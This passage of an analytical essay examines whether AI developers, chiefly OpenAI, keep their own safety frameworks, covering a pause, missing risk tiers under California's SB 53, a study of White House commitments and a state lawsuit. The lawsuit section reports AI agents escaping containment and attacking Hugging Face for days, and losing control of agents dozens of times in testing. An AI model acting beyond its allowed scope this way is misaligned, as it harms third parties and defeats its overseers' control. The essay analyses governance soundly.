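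OpenAI released Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing the pause, and rated it Critical for cybersecurity. The release complied with the framework only if the company had by then written the missing standard and met it. Read literally, the rule lets OpenAI resume development as soon as it has specified the safeguards, so it could end that part of the halt by writing a document.

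OpenAI's pause is still the best evidence that a written rule at the company can stop work. OpenAI paused before it was sure that Astra was Critical, and some of the pause was costly. But the break-in was reason enough to pause, so this is weak evidence that the rule itself made a difference.

### Missing risk tiers

A simpler allegation followed in September. In May 2026 OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. The framework requires OpenAI to assess each new model in four categories (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. The tier determines which safeguards the model needs.

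Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for its three major releases since then (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and Astra). The Midas Project counted at least three breaches of the law that year. OpenAI said it was confident it complied, and said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But that framework has no category for loss of control, the danger the July break-in had just made prominent.

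The company may have assigned the tiers privately. If it didn't, this is a clearer breach than the one alleged over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the rule is precise and would have been easy to obey. It would also weaken the idea that companies break rules only when obeying them is a burden.

### California's lawsuit

The most serious consequence so far came on 16 November, when California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models. According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. The state also says OpenAI has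 admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it had produced since July. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, but breaking another law can itself count as unfair competition in California.

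The state sued fairly quickly, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. An order to give up profits could cost far more than SB 53's fines. But an attack on another company prompted the suit, and a launch that skips a safeguard and harms nobody may never lead to one. The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex had been public for nine months when the state sued, and OpenAI had released several stronger models since.

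### How often do companies keep voluntary promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides more systematic evidence of how often companies keep their word than a few notorious cases can. The researchers studied 16 companies that had signed eight commitments to the White House in 2023 or 2024, including commitments to test models before release and protect model weights. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

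The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual company scores it reports.

One of the 30 questions bears directly on halts. The question was whether a company gave its trust and safety teams adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection had published enough to earn the point. Among other things, both had made safety assessments part of their pre-launch process. OpenAI, the top scorer overall, did not earn it.

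A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it scored zero. Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made images and sound, largely because those that made neither got full marks. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even where the company did something else that undermined it. None of the scores measured whether a company had waited when a rule required it to.

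There seems to be no regular rating of whether each developer follows its own framework. Stelling and colleagues scored only the wording of frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is closer, but it grades safety practices in general. The best grade in its December 2025 edition was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so companies may think it grades harshly.

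### What outsiders can't see

Watchdogs and reporters notice when a company publicly breaks a rule, but outsiders may never learn about a launch that it quietly delayed by a month to finish a safeguard. Suppose a company had 20 launches that its rules might delay, and it followed the rules in 18 of them. If outsiders heard about both breaches but only three of the launches where it complied, they would think it broke its rules 40% of the time, when the true figure was 10%.

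Compliance gets less attention than alleged breaches, even when it is public. Bengio and colleagues noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. Few people remember this as three companies following their own rules, though the safeguards probably affected more users than any of the alleged breaches.

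Other biases make companies look better than they are. Some breaches stay secret, and a company that isn't monitoring a model may not know about its own breaches. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If a state with legal powers struggles to get the facts, a watchdog reading safety reports will miss a great deal.

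Vague rules also hide failures, because nobody can prove that a company broke them. The Midas Project could make its case about risk tiers only because OpenAI had promised something specific, rather than just "appropriate measures". Counting alleged breaches therefore makes companies with precise rules look worse, which may be another reason why OpenAI appears so often.

Companies can also change a rule before it applies. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a core risk category in April 2025. GPT-4o had received its medium rating because of that category a year earlier. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it had to comply, and dropped its pledge to pause nine months before it met its research-automation threshold. None of these changes counts as a breach, and some may have been sensible, but they affect an engineer who had been working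 towards the old standard in much the same way a breach would.

### What should staff expect?

Whether developers follow their own rules depends on what the rules require. When a policy calls for a safeguard that is already built, as with the misuse protections on GPT-5.3-Codex, staff can reasonably expect the company to use it. They should be much less confident that the company would carry out a long halt that depends on disputed evidence. There seems to be no public case in which a written rule by itself kept a finished model off the market for months.

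The cases also affect another assumption in Larkfield's calculation, that people seeking a softer rule or result would succeed 50% of the time. In February 2026, OpenAI's reading of its own framework prevailed, at least until after the launch. If cases like this convinced Larkfield's staff that the success rate was 80%, safety work would be the better choice only when p was above 0.75, instead of 0.3. A company that wins an argument about its own rule may therefore weaken the incentive to prepare for the next one, even if its interpretation was right.

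No executive in these cases is publicly known to have lost pay or a job specifically for launching too early. Altman's dismissal comes closest, but it had several causes, and he was reinstated after five days.

Employees have better evidence than outsiders. They know about launches their company delayed without announcing it, which should raise their estimate of p, and about tests that colleagues convinced others to disregard, which should lower it.
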